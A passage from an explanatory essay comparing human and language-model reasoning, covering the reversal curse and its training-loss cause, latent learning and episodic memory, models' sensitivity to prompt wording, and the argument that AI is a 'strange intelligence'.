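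Researchers could also run the opposite test by training a model on text containing a fallacy that no human makes. If the model learned it as easily as it learns human fallacies, copying would be enough to explain the human ones. Richardson and colleagues used new problems, which rules out memorised answers, but the models could still have copied a general tendency to make these errors. They also mention that stronger models may have trained on more examples of faulty human reasoning.

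### The reversal curse

Some errors models make look quite unlike human errors. Suppose a model learns the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", which is about an invented person, during training. It can complete the sentence when given her name, but it will often fail when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023.

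The cause lies in how models learn. For a sentence that names A, then a relation r, then B, the training error is

−log P(A) − log P(r | A) − log P(B | A, r).

Each term is the error in predicting the next part of the sentence from the parts before it, so training improves the model's prediction of the film from the director. Answering the reversed question requires P(A | B, r⁻¹), where r⁻¹ is the inverse relation, "was directed by". The sum doesn't include this probability, so training on that sentence doesn't teach the model to predict the director from the film.

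Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that the problem persists. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, they trained models on made-up facts, most of them stated in both directions, and tested the models on the reverse of facts stated in only one direction. Models with ordinary next-word training scored close to zero. One remedy is to hide words in a sentence and train the model to restore them, so that it sometimes has to predict the director from the film. On invented celebrities, this raised a small Gemma model's accuracy to 45 percent. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the sentence, accuracy fell to zero.

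Even in the successful models, the internal activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. This suggests that the models store the two separately instead of learning one fact that they can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that they might have missed a more complicated link between the two.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failures to the order of words in training, not to trouble understanding that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". When models saw facts in both orders, their accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. This is presumably why chatbots seldom have trouble with famous facts, which people have written in both orders many times. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test must also ask for the right inverse.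 If Ann's mother is Beth, for example, it follows that Beth's child is Ann, but not that Beth's mother is Ann.

None of these studies taught people the same facts, so we can only guess how people would score. Someone who remembered reading about Barrington could probably name her when asked about the film. But direction matters in human memory too. Most people can't recite the alphabet backwards, and in the DRM task false memories of "sleep" depend on how readily the other words bring "sleep" to mind, not on how readily "sleep" brings them to mind. People and models may therefore differ only in degree, although a score near zero would be surprising in a person.

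Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Latent learning* that models lack the episodic memory people have. Models reverse a fact easily if the sentence is in their context, and fail only when they have to rely on their weights. The paper compares this with experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water in it. When the rats were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them. In some experiments, damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for episodic memory, impaired this ability.

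On this view, a person can recall the original sentence and work out its reverse, but a model can't, because its weights hold what it learned from the sentence but no record of encountering it. When the team gave models an artificial memory that always fetched the relevant training example, the models did better on many tests of this kind. This supports de Boer and colleagues' claim that episodic memory is a fundamental difference between people and language models. Search tools and stored notes can reduce this difference by putting the missing text back in the model's context.

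### Wording and variation

The way a question is presented, such as its framing or the order of its premises, can change the answers of both people and models. Studdiford and Lupyan found that both could usually tell where Ali must be if Ali pushes on a wagon and it moves. But when told that Ali is in the wagon and pushes on it, both tended to get the outcome wrong.

But models also react to changes that ought to matter even less. When Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues scored the models' raw probabilities, several models rated every argument valid, whatever its logic or content. This happened less when the researchers removed the instructions before the question. De Langis and colleagues found with memory tests that rewording a prompt can reverse which of two models does better. Instructions affect people too, but someone who can judge arguments would be very unlikely to start accepting all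 of them because of an introductory paragraph.

Answers also vary more between people than between repeated runs of a model. When Wu and colleagues put the same question to a model repeatedly, its answers barely varied, so to compare it with a group of people, they had to ask it to estimate how answers would be distributed. A model can match the average person quite well without its answers varying as a group's do. Studdiford and Lupyan found that different models made strikingly similar mistakes, as did the image-recognition networks in Geirhos and colleagues' study of error consistency.

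### Strange intelligence

Some models have solved problems that few people could solve but miscounted the letters in a word. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) disagree with the common criticism that such lapses prove a model isn't really intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless goals and environments, and no principled way to weigh them against one another, so we can't place every mind on a single line from less to more intelligent.

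If intelligence were a single scale, a mistake that no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, might show that a system was far below us on it. Without such a scale, the mistake shows only that the system has a blind spot. Optical illusions fool us too, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that, for the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

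They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. This distinction is close to the one between weak and strong equivalence, except that familiarity comes in degrees. They expect AI to be strange in both ways, arguing that because its design is so different from a brain's, it will use different methods and fail on different tasks.

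People and models could use the same methods despite their different designs, because different parts can carry out the same procedure. Their failures are better evidence of whether they do. If people and models worked in the same way, we would expect few mistakes like inventing a chicken called Henrietta or recalling a fact in only one direction. Such mistakes count against Hinton's claim that models are like us, but they give little support to Marcus's view that models' understanding is superficial.

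However, an odd failure can reveal not just a blind spot but how a system achieved its successes. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. This showed that he hadn't been doing arithmetic, but not that he was stupid, since reading tiny changes in a stranger's face is an impressive skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out that kind of conclusion about a model. When GPT-3 failed on slightly altered stories about false beliefs, it was reasonable to doubt that it had followed the characters' beliefs in the original ones, whatever else it could do.
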